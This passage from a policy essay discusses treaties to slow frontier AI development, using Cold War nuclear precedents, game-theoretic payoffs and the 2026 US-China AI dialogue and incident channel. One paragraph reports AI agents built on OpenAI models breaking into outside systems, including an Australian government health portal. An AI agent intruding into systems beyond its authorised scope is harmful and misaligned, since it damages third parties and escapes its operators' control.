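The MIRI draft relies on more familiar measures. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then use other means to disrupt a project that continued. A version of Article I quoted in "Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions" would also require each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty. That could stop a small state from winning the race while the great powers hold back. Against China or the United States, it would again mean taking the risk of sabotaging a nuclear power.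 Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country could need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

### Who gives something up first

A country that is behind has little reason to accept a treaty that keeps it behind, and the leader has little reason to accept one that ends its lead. The American plan for controlling atomic energy failed partly because of this problem. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a proposal to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, inspect everywhere and punish violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

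The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying the bombs first and negotiating controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

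The United States and China are closer to each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, and they could take smaller steps, such as declaring some of their chips, then letting inspectors count them, and only then limiting training. But they may still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, who would control it and how soon it might arrive, whereas in 1946 everybody knew what an atomic bomb could do.

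Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Most countries accepted this bargain, and most have kept their side of it. But many of them had American or Soviet protection, and few were close to building a bomb, so they gave up less than China would by accepting second place in AI. India never joined, and its first nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that receives powerful AI models or research methods could divert them in the same way, and copied software would be much harder to track than reactor fuel.

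Plan A offers China more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its non-nuclear members. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this makes the plan easier to accept in Beijing but unacceptable in Washington. Chinese companies would get access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. A treaty that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if both governments feared a common disaster, they would still have to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects military sites.

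The objection is strong against any treaty that tries to fix the balance of power permanently. It is weaker if both governments think they are in a stag hunt, because each would then accept a less favourable share to avoid a race. In RAND's numbers at $c=25$, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country and mutual racing 35. If a treaty left the United States with 45 and China with 75, the United States would still prefer the treaty to a mutual race. But it would get 51 by racing while China held back, so the treaty would need a penalty of more than 6 to keep it from cheating. An equal split would need no penalty, because each country would already get more by complying than by cheating. A lopsided treaty is therefore possible, but it needs stronger enforcement on the side that has given up more.

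### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already led the first session in the United States that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that they set the next one for 27 November. In early December it was still unclear whether that session had taken place or achieved anything.

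Neither side has promised to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the September summit that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven-month average in Epoch AI's index, and said he didn't want to open American AI up to China. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he called at least minimal safeguards a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that he was asked what these would be and said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

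The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on American television on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account of the meeting calls for keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific military limits. The understanding Bessent described is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because it could require a commander to approve every strike or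 only the operation as a whole.

Even if both countries obeyed it fully, the understanding wouldn't slow the race to transformative AI. A company could train a superintelligence without a machine making any military decision. Neither side could easily check what happens inside the other's command posts, where commanders may be tempted to let machines decide faster than an enemy can. VOA cites Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the Chinese military has sought this kind of speed.

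These agreements therefore leave the payoffs in the game between the two countries almost unchanged. Neither country has agreed to hold back, so there is nothing to inspect and no breach to punish. If the talks ended, a country would lose little compared with what it might expect to gain from winning the race. The talks do bring repeated contact, which could change what each side believes about the other. In the Amsterdam experiment, conversation helped much more when the players could make promises. So far, the two governments are talking without promising anything about the pace of development. Trump's remark about brakes may even have made a Chinese promise less likely, since a country that expects its rival to race whatever happens has no reason to hold back.

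More immediately, the incident channel could prevent retaliation for an accident by letting a country explain it quickly and credibly. VOA reports that in 2026 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, including an Australian government health portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either country would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A credible explanation could also keep a future treaty from collapsing over a false alarm, although a cheat could use the channel to explain away a real breach.

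The channel still needs rules. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the November agenda could include common definitions of serious risks, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article says Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

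Under a reporting rule, the two countries would make a series of small promises, and each could see whether the other kept them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them. OpenAI's training pause in September followed the kind of incident such a rule might cover. If the rule had required reports within a few days, Beijing could have learned of the incident while the pause was still under way.
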